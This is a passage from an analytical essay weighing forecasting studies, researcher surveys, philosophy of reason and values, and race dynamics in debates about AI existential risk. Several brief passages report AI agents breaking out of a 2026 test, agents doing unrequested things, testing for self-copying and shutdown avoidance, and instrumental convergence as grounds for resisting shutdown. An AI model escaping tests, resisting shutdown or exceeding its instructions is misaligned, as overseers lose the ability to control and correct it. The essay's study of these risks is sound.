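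The sceptics had a good reason for this distrust. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen, and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is only about 3%. But the sceptics' summary left out that the same arithmetic can support either side, depending on whether disaster or safety needs the longer chain of events. If survival requires five things to go right, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of survival is only about 59%.

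*Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, also traces the dispute over existential risk to different beliefs about what causes a complex system's behaviour. One side thinks that people design it, and the other thinks that much of it emerges without anyone planning it. Andreessen and Soares disagree about the same thing.

People on both sides of the 2023 study spent weeks reasoning carefully about the strongest arguments against their views. They disagreed about how quickly the world changes and how far to trust a long argument, and calling one side "fear" and the other "rationality" does not describe that disagreement. The sceptics also did not think that people could set the concern aside. Many of them considered their own estimates worryingly high, and a 0.12% chance of losing everyone now alive amounts to about ten million expected deaths.

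### What might change their minds

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said that a real demonstration would persuade them more than theory. The concerned group would worry less if AI progressed for years without one.

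Yet the researchers expected even a top crux to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. An invented example shows why. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and sees a 10% chance that testers will find these abilities. If finding them would raise the sceptic's estimate to 0.5%, not finding them should lower it to about 0.06%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their likelihood, must average 0.1%. Either way, the estimate would stay far below 20%.

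The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in 2026 are closer to a real demonstration than anything the participants had seen in 2023. But breaking out of a test is not the same as surviving a determined attempt to shut them down, so a sceptic could raise a low estimate only a little without being inconsistent.

### Who was right about the speed of progress

By the second half of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

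But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology, such as hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. Expecting little change usually works well in forecasting, but it led to poor forecasts about AI.

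The pattern continued in the 18 months of forecasts that Todd (2026) scored in October for *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

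Todd, a writer on AI who had expected faster progress than most, also underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had scored 94% by September of that year. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem, like the Millennium Prize Problems, by December 2027, but OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to such a problem in September 2026.

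Some cautious forecasts were right. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there has been none. That fits the sceptics' view that the world changes slowly even when a technology advances quickly.

### Why speed and danger are different questions

A forecaster can be wrong about when AI will solve a mathematics problem and still be right about whether people will be able to control AI. Similarly, someone who underestimated how fast solar panels would spread could still have been right about whether they were safe.

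In the 2023 study, the sceptics gave very capable AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12%. If they became certain that such AI would arrive, and nothing else changed, their estimate of catastrophe would rise only to about 0.13%. Most of the gap between the two groups' estimates came from what they expected to happen after such systems arrived.

The institute's later results support the same conclusion. Participants who had been more accurate on the 38 questions were neither more nor less worried about existential risks than the others. The results therefore give no reason to prefer the sceptics' estimates on the basis of accuracy, or to adopt the experts' estimates because the superforecasters made mistakes about AI.

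But speed does matter, because the sceptics gave AI a 30% chance of doing severe harm within a thousand years and spread that risk over the whole period. If AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future in 2050 instead of 2450, much of the risk may fall in this century. Sceptics who relied on a slow timetable should therefore be more worried than they were in 2023, though Todd's results cannot show how much more.

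One way to separate the two questions is to ask how dangerous AI would be if progress were fast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave roughly a 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. Without that assumption, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected little change.

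### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys on extreme outcomes come from AI Impacts, a research group. Katja Grace has led four of them since 2016 and defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the latest, from December 2024, which Scott Alexander cited, more than half of the researchers put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. Yet the median researcher did not expect AI to solve an open problem like those of the Millennium Prize until about 2054, so many people who greatly underestimated AI's progress still thought it very dangerous.

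*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of the people Grace's team contacted. Because so few replied, the result could be too high if worried researchers were more likely to answer, or too low if they were less likely to.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar loss of power. Other researchers, chosen at random, were asked about the chance of this happening because people could not control AI. Their median answer was 10%, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one. Mentioning loss of control probably made a disaster easier to imagine, so the difference between 5% and 10% does not deserve much weight.

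An open-ended question gives a very different impression. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation, and 4% alignment and control. Karanam takes this as a corrective to headlines about extinction. It does show that most researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but not that they think it very unlikely. A researcher could put the risk at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

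Researchers may also want to slow AI down without expecting it to kill everyone. In a survey covered by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

### Knowledge and temperament

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Only about a fifth of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the main reason for expecting a capable system to resist shutdown. The correlation is evidence against the idea that concern comes from knowing too little, but it doesn't show that learning the arguments makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

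There is less evidence about temperament. Rosenberg and his colleagues noticed that the sceptics worked longer, met more deadlines and answered more emails, which suggests they may have been more conscientious. Early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. The study had only 22 participants, so these are ideas for further research. Neither trait is the same as anxiety, and even a proven link with anxiety would not show whether anxious people overestimate the danger or calm people underestimate it.

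### Self-selection, friends and money

A sceptic can reply that the concerned experts are an unusual group. People often choose to work on AI safety because they are already worried, so a poll of safety experts partly measures who entered the field. The 2023 study recruited its concerned participants through staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism movement, in which many people devote money or careers to reducing AI risk.

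Self-selection can have a large effect. Before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate of the risk was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, though the question was also slightly different and AI had advanced in the meantime.

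Group pressure is harder to measure. Someone whose friends and employer all expect a catastrophe may find it hard to stop believing in one. Another reader of the Forecasting Research Institute summary added that safety researchers have a flattering reason to believe in the danger, because if they are right they may be among the most important people in history. The superforecasters would have risked little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%, but they did not. This is a better argument than the charge that people concerned about AI belong to a cult, because it compares the two groups' incentives.

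But most people who publicly dismiss the danger are not superforecasters. Some are investors and executives who would lose money if governments slowed AI down, and they too have colleagues who share their views. In the 2023 study, both groups found it very informative to know whether their own peers would change their minds, so the sceptics were also open to their peers' influence.

Financial interest does not reliably decide what people believe. Karanam found that researchers in industry and universities were about equally likely to name existential risk as their main worry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a "real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research.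 Many signatories presumably own shares that such controls could devalue, though the controls could also protect their employers from new competitors.

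## Whether rationality answers the concern about human values

Forecasting studies test how well people estimate a danger, but not whether people who reason well want the right things, which matters for both versions of the worry about human values. If better reasoning reliably led to better aims, cleverer people would use their power more kindly and cleverer machines would come to care about us, so Andreessen's advice to "apply rationality instead" would largely answer the worry. Philosophers have argued for almost three centuries about whether reason can produce better aims.

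### What reason can choose

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). People can use reason to work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and to discover causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes. He uses arithmetic to work out the amount, but his wish to pay it has to come from something else.

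Hume concluded that reason is the "slave of the passions", by which he meant desires and emotions. A passion is not a claim about the world, so it cannot be true or false. He thought people could call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or leads someone to choose means that will not work. Even then, the mistake is in the judgement, not the passion. He therefore wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the ...".

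He was not recommending this preference, and he thought benevolence came naturally to people. But if he is right, an appeal to reason can correct people's beliefs and plans without making them care whether humanity survives.

Hume also noticed that people mistake calm desires for reason, because neither produces much feeling. An investor who calmly wants to make money from AI may look more rational than a parent who is frightened of it. Both have desires as well as beliefs, and we can judge which of them is reasoning better only by examining their beliefs.

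Unlike Hume, Immanuel Kant held that reason itself gives people a moral law, and that without this law, skill at satisfying desires is only well-organised selfishness. Max Weber shared much of Kant's outlook but thought the law had lost its authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared the competing values of modern life to warring gods, and held that scholars can be objective about means but not about ends. An economist might estimate how many lives AI could save by speeding up medical research, and how much risk an earlier release would add. On Weber's view, no one could then calculate whether the cures are worth the risk.

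Weber still thought reason could help people examine their ends, by showing them what their values commit them to and where those values conflict. He also observed that devotion to an absolute value looks irrational to anyone who weighs every end against the others. Someone who refuses on principle to gamble with humanity's survival and someone who would accept a 1% risk of extinction in return for a cure for cancer may each think the other irrational, so advising both to be rational would not bring them closer to agreement.

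### Bostrom's thesis about intelligence and goals

Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, applied a similar idea to machines. His orthogonality thesis takes its name from a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals, the things a system pursues for their own sake, on the other. By intelligence he means roughly instrumental rationality. He claims that nearly every point on the graph represents a possible mind. The exceptions include very simple systems, which may lack the memory for complicated goals, and minds that want to be stupid and can alter themselves, which would not stay intelligent for long.

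Hume's theory supports the thesis, because if it is right, a machine could learn every fact about ethics without being motivated to act on any of them. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's theory. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

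Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be a superb planner, and that planning ability matters most when we want to predict what a powerful system will do.

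The most serious objection is that moral truths may motivate anyone who fully understands them. If they do, and a superintelligent system would understand nearly everything, a large part of Bostrom's graph is empty. Bostrom answers that a system could be excellent at finding means but lack whatever faculty is needed to fully understand moral truths. This answer makes the thesis true partly by defining intelligence narrowly, but the narrow definition is what matters for safety, because a system with a harmful goal needs only skill at finding means to be dangerous.

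*Arguing Orthogonality* defends a more limited claim in three steps. It first argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal are physically possible. It then argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with a very wide range of goals. From this it concludes that any superintelligent agent people could build, directly or through other machines, could also be built with a very wide range of goals.

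Both versions are claims about what is possible, so neither shows that a dangerous goal is likely. Bostrom thought a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values. That looks less certain now that AI systems learn from human writing. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a blog post about his later book, points out that Bostrom's replies to critics rely on the assumption that a machine could have stable and overriding final goals. It is not obvious that today's chatbots have such goals, since users can talk them into playing very different characters.

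Bostrom gives a reason to expect more capable agents to have stable goals, since an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps it. A mother offered a pill that would make her perfectly happy but indifferent to her children would probably refuse it, and greater intelligence would only help her see how her indifference would harm them. Bostrom mentions exceptions, such as an agent that wants to become more compassionate, or one that changes its goals so that others will trust it.

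### Pinker, Singer and moral progress

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made one of the best-known arguments that reasoning does change people's ends. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981) he compared reason to an escalator that can take people further than they meant to go. He argued that people who live in groups have to justify their conduct to one another, and since "because it benefits me" convinces nobody else, they need reasons that would apply to anyone in the same position. Once they argue like this within a group, they struggle to explain why the same reasons shouldn't apply to foreigners or, Singer adds, to animals that can suffer.

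The psychologist Steven Pinker used this idea in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) to help explain a long decline in violence. Part of his evidence is the Flynn effect, the rise in raw scores on intelligence tests over the twentieth century. *We are reasoning better how to avoid violence according to Steven Pinker* (2011) quotes a review in which Singer wrote that an average teenager at the time would have had an IQ of 130 by the standards of 1910, higher than about 98% of people in 1910.

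According to Big Think, Pinker argues that better reasoning helped people step back from their narrow point of view and think in universal terms. He calls the result a "moral Flynn effect", though he described the idea only as "not crazy". Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* makes the bolder claim that the skill people use to group dogs and rabbits as mammals has also helped them see strangers as fellow human beings.

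As further evidence, Pinker writes in *Enlightenment Wars* that slavery and genocide are as old as civilisation, and that only in the Enlightenment did people single them out as moral evils and try to get rid of them. The British campaign against the slave trade fits these dates, but it owed a great deal to religion, since nine of the twelve founders of the 1787 committee were Quakers. Moral criticism of slavery is also much older than the Enlightenment. The bishop Gregory of Nyssa attacked slave-owning in the fourth century.

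Reason is only one of the five historical forces in Pinker's account. *Swords into Syllogisms*, in The New Atlantis, lists the others as the power of the state, commerce, cosmopolitanism and "feminization", roughly the growing influence of women. Several of these grew over the same centuries, so it is hard to measure how much reason contributed.

Some cases are also awkward for the view that reasoning improves conduct. Germany had some of the best universities in the world before 1933, and eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates. IdeaFestival's *Our broad, sober, rational, far-reaching sympathies* quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who found Pinker's book self-congratulatory about educated liberals. Schwitzgebel had reason for doubt from his own research. He and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors and found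 that 60% of ethicists thought it wrong to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy, but the ethicists were not detectably less likely to have eaten meat at their last evening meal.

Hume could accept most of Pinker's history. On Hume's theory, people already felt some sympathy, and reasoning showed them that more people were like themselves. Singer once held something close to Hume's view, but later came to think that reason can discover moral truths that do not depend on anyone's desires.

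On either reading, human values can improve, though the improvement took generations. This history is not enough to support Melanie Mitchell's belief, which Swoboda and colleagues discuss, that a superintelligent system would care about our values. Pinker's evidence comes from social animals who began with some sympathy and had to live with one another. Training on human writing may give AI systems a similar starting point, but a system that reasoned its way to Singer's impartial concern for every creature that can suffer might not rank human interests as highly as we would like.

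### A race between two rational developers

Good values may not be enough either, because people who reason well can still produce a result that none of them wants. Suppose two companies, A and B, must each either pause work on a more powerful AI system until they know how to check it or race ahead. In the table, A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
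| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. They both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company has reasoned badly, and neither has to be greedy. A might race because it cares about safety and thinks B would be more careless.

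A binding agreement can change the result. If it imposes a penalty of 1.5 on each company that races, the payoff from racing falls to 2.5 when the other company pauses and 0.5 when it races. Pausing yields 3 and 1 in those cases, so it becomes the better choice whatever the other company does.

Inspection can deter cheating even without a penalty, if a company can respond to what the inspectors find. Suppose the companies agree to pause for a year, but A cheats. If B finds out after three months and joins the race, A gets 4 for a quarter of the year and 2 for the rest. That averages 2.5, less than the 3 it would have had by pausing. A gains from cheating only if it can hide it for more than six months.

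Repeated dealings help in a similar way. Suppose B pauses until A races, then races in every later round. If there is an 80% chance of another round after each one, A can expect a total of 15 points from always pausing and 12 from racing. Pausing is at least as good as racing whenever that chance is 50% or more. But the threat of future punishment no longer deters racing if both companies know which round is the last, or if the winner of one round gains a lead that nobody can ever close. Many people in the AI industry expect such a lead.

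### Whether the payoffs fit AI

The table leaves out the danger of racing. Suppose that racing, by one company or both, brings a 10% chance of a catastrophe worth −16 to each of them. Racing alone is then worth 2 on average (90% of 4, minus 1.6). If both race, each gets 0.2 on average, and a company that pauses while its rival races gets −0.7. A company should now pause if it expects its rival to pause, because 3 is better than 2, but it should still race if it expects its rival to race, because 0.2 is better than −0.7. Both companies could therefore understand the danger perfectly and still race because neither trusts the other to pause.

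With these invented numbers, racing alone is better than a shared pause if the risk is below 5%. The median superforecaster and the median expert in the 2022 tournament both put the risk of extinction from AI below that, while the concerned group in the 2023 study put the risk of existential catastrophe far above it. Companies with different views of the risk may therefore disagree about which game they are playing. If Andreessen is right that the danger is negligible and the benefits are enormous, racing could be better for both companies than pausing, and there would be no dilemma.

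Real companies do sometimes pause. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter about the industry, reports that by late September OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July, while it and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which their agents did things nobody had asked for. A company whose best choice was always to race would not have done this. But a short pause may do a company little harm, and may also protect it from lawsuits and faulty products, so these pauses are only weak evidence about whether rivals could keep to a long one.

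Inspectors could count large data centres fairly easily, but a better training method is much easier to hide. The table also shows payoffs only for the companies, while everyone else shares the risk and has no move in the game, which is one reason to involve governments. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for controls that no company could provide alone.

### Jonas and Sunstein on fear

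Andreessen contrasts rationality with panic, and many people assume that fear and reason are opposites. Hume wrote that fear, like hope, is a passion that can rest on a false belief. By his test, fear of AI is unreasonable if the danger does not exist, and so is hope for a golden age if none is coming. He also wrote that a passion gives way as soon as someone sees the mistake behind it, which is less convincing, because many people dread flying even though they know it is safer than driving.

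In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that fear helps people discover what they value, because they recognise it most clearly when it is under threat. He called his method the "heuristics of fear". Since nobody has yet experienced the worst effects of a new technology, he thought people have a duty to imagine them and to let themselves be moved. When forecasts conflict, Jonas would give more weight to the bad one. He argued that large technical projects, unlike evolution, take big steps that leave little time for correction, and that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence, however much there is to gain.

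Some philosophers think that emotions contain judgements, which supports Jonas. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) that someone who fears a thing judges, among other things, that it threatens something important and that they cannot fully control it. Other people can examine that judgement like any other. Aristotle observed that fear makes people deliberate, and that nobody deliberates about a hopeless situation. The nervous passenger is a problem for this theory, because she seems to judge the flight both safe and dangerous.

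The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more suspicious of fear. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argues that strong emotion makes people neglect probability. He cites an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid an electric shock. The typical answer was $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was less frightening, a loss of $20, people offered $1 and $18, which followed the odds much more closely.

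Sunstein also complains that frightened people overlook the risks of precaution, as some governments did when they replaced nuclear power with coal. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the next year as a result.

Jonas's rule of following the worst forecast works poorly when there are bad forecasts both for developing AI and for holding it back. One person imagines an AI system escaping control, and another imagines an engineered plague that AI could have stopped. The rule also gives the most influence to whoever can tell the worst story.

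Jonas and Sunstein are closer than they seem. Jonas meant a fear that people deliberately call up after studying a danger, and Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Fear can help people notice what might go wrong, but it is a poor guide to how much they should give up to prevent it.

Numerical estimates can help with that second decision. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) notes that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. An insurer has to state how likely an event is and how much it would cost, so other people can challenge the figures. This would work better for a cyberattack on hospitals than for extinction. Nobody would be left to make a claim if humanity died out, so an insurer would have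 no financial reason to estimate the probability carefully.

### Moral enhancement

If human values are too far behind our technology, one possible response is to improve people. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue for this in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They start by claiming that harming is easier than helping. A driver could kill several people in a minute but will rarely get the chance to save as many. Technology increases both powers, to the point where a small group may be able to kill millions. But human morality evolved in small groups. People care most about those close to them, feel little more for a million victims than for one, and blame themselves much more for what they do than for what they fail to prevent.

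Persson and Savulescu think moral education has been too slow to correct this. Making people cleverer without making them kinder would increase the danger, because more people would be able to build terrible weapons. They therefore want scientists to look for drugs or genetic treatments that, alongside ordinary education, would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

The philosopher John Harris replied in a 2011 article, and later in *How to Be Good* (2016), that such treatments would threaten the freedom to do wrong, and that there is no virtue in doing what one cannot help doing. He also thinks reason is the best available means of moral improvement. Racism, for example, depends partly on false beliefs, and correcting those takes evidence and argument rather than a drug.

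Persson and Savulescu answer that a naturally kind person is no less free than a cruel one, so a treatment that made people kinder wouldn't necessarily make them less free. That seems right for a mild, voluntary treatment, but Harris's objection is stronger against a compulsory one. Hume's argument also bears on their disagreement, because Harris's remedy works on people who mean well but believe something false, and does much less for someone who fully understands the harm and doesn't mind it.

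The practical objections to moral enhancement are stronger. In 2005, researchers reported that people who inhaled the hormone oxytocin trusted strangers with more money in a game, but a larger study in 2020 failed to confirm the effect. Making people more trusting would also not necessarily make them good. And a treatment would have to reach almost everyone. Suppose that one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would kill everybody if they could. A treatment that cured 99% of them would leave 80, and people who plan to kill are the least likely to take it.

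### Better institutions

Institutions can protect people from one another without making anyone kinder. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, start from nearly the same premise as Persson and Savulescu, that destructive uses of an invention are easier to find than constructive ones. They think each invention causes a shock that lasts until laws, customs and international agreements have adapted to it, and they conclude that society has lost its ability to absorb these shocks consistently. Society probably never absorbed them consistently, since American states were slow to compensate injured workers and the world was slow to give up leaded petrol. But its ability to absorb them could still be inadequate now, even if it has never been better.

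Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are more hopeful. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change, and they think that change will be slower than the improvement in AI's capabilities. They chart the current debate on two axes, how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many heads of AI companies score high only on the first, because they expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's harshest critics share that expectation, so they concentrate on slowing the technology down. Others recognise the obstacles but treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and try to keep AI out.

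Kapoor and two colleagues want to take both seriously. They give the example of medicine, where AI may soon find promising drugs quickly but clinical trials will still take years. They go further than defenders of the present system often do, asking whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators would have to change. They also want institutions to concentrate on resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. A water company, for example, is resilient if its staff can run the pumps by hand when the software fails.

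This directly answers the lag concern, since it identifies what is lagging and proposes to speed it up. Slow adoption would also give institutions more time, but adoption can be slower than laboratory progress and still be too fast for safety. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming part of the core functions of American infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks.

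Kapoor and his colleagues treat alignment as one part of a broad set of defences, partly because they doubt that rapid progress will carry over to every kind of work. AI does very well on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but in the group's first open-ended tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. Kapoor's group plans to repeat the tests as models improve, which could show whether its doubts are wrong.

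Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, and objected to treating it as a separate species. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but the argument has the same weakness as Andreessen's remarks about cults. A better objection is that the comparison with electricity assumes people will stay in control, which is the point in dispute. Backup pumps would help after an accident or an ordinary cyberattack, but might do little against a system that could plan around them.

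### An answer to the lag concern

Hume's point about ends matters less to the lag concern than it first appears. Almost everybody wants humanity to survive, so people can cooperate to prevent a catastrophe without agreeing about ultimate values. They disagree about how large the risks are and how much risk is acceptable. Evidence can narrow the first disagreement, and open argument about trade-offs can sometimes narrow the second.

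The race example shows why it is not enough for each person to reason well separately. To answer the lag concern, an appeal to reason would have to identify a dangerous power, describe an arrangement under which restraint is each party's best choice, and give grounds for expecting that arrangement to be ready in time. Andreessen's appeal does none of this. Kapoor and his colleagues come much closer, but their proposals are new, and they have not yet shown that institutions can change fast enough. The lag concern therefore remains reasonable as a claim about speed.

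### An answer to misalignment

Better human reasoning would help with misalignment only if it helped people build and check the machines. Making the machines more rational is no safeguard unless reason leads every sufficiently intelligent mind to good ends. Pinker's history does not show that it does, and Bostrom gives good reasons to doubt it.

An adequate answer would resemble the safety case engineers make before a new type of aircraft carries passengers. Developers would have to explain why their training method should produce the aims they intended, and try hard to find evidence that it had not, including when the system could not tell it was being tested. They would also have to show that people could still correct the system if both the method and the tests had failed. Hume and Bostrom cannot tell us how such an investigation would turn out. If it went well for very capable systems,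 people who fear extinction would have a good reason to worry less, whatever had happened with earlier technologies.
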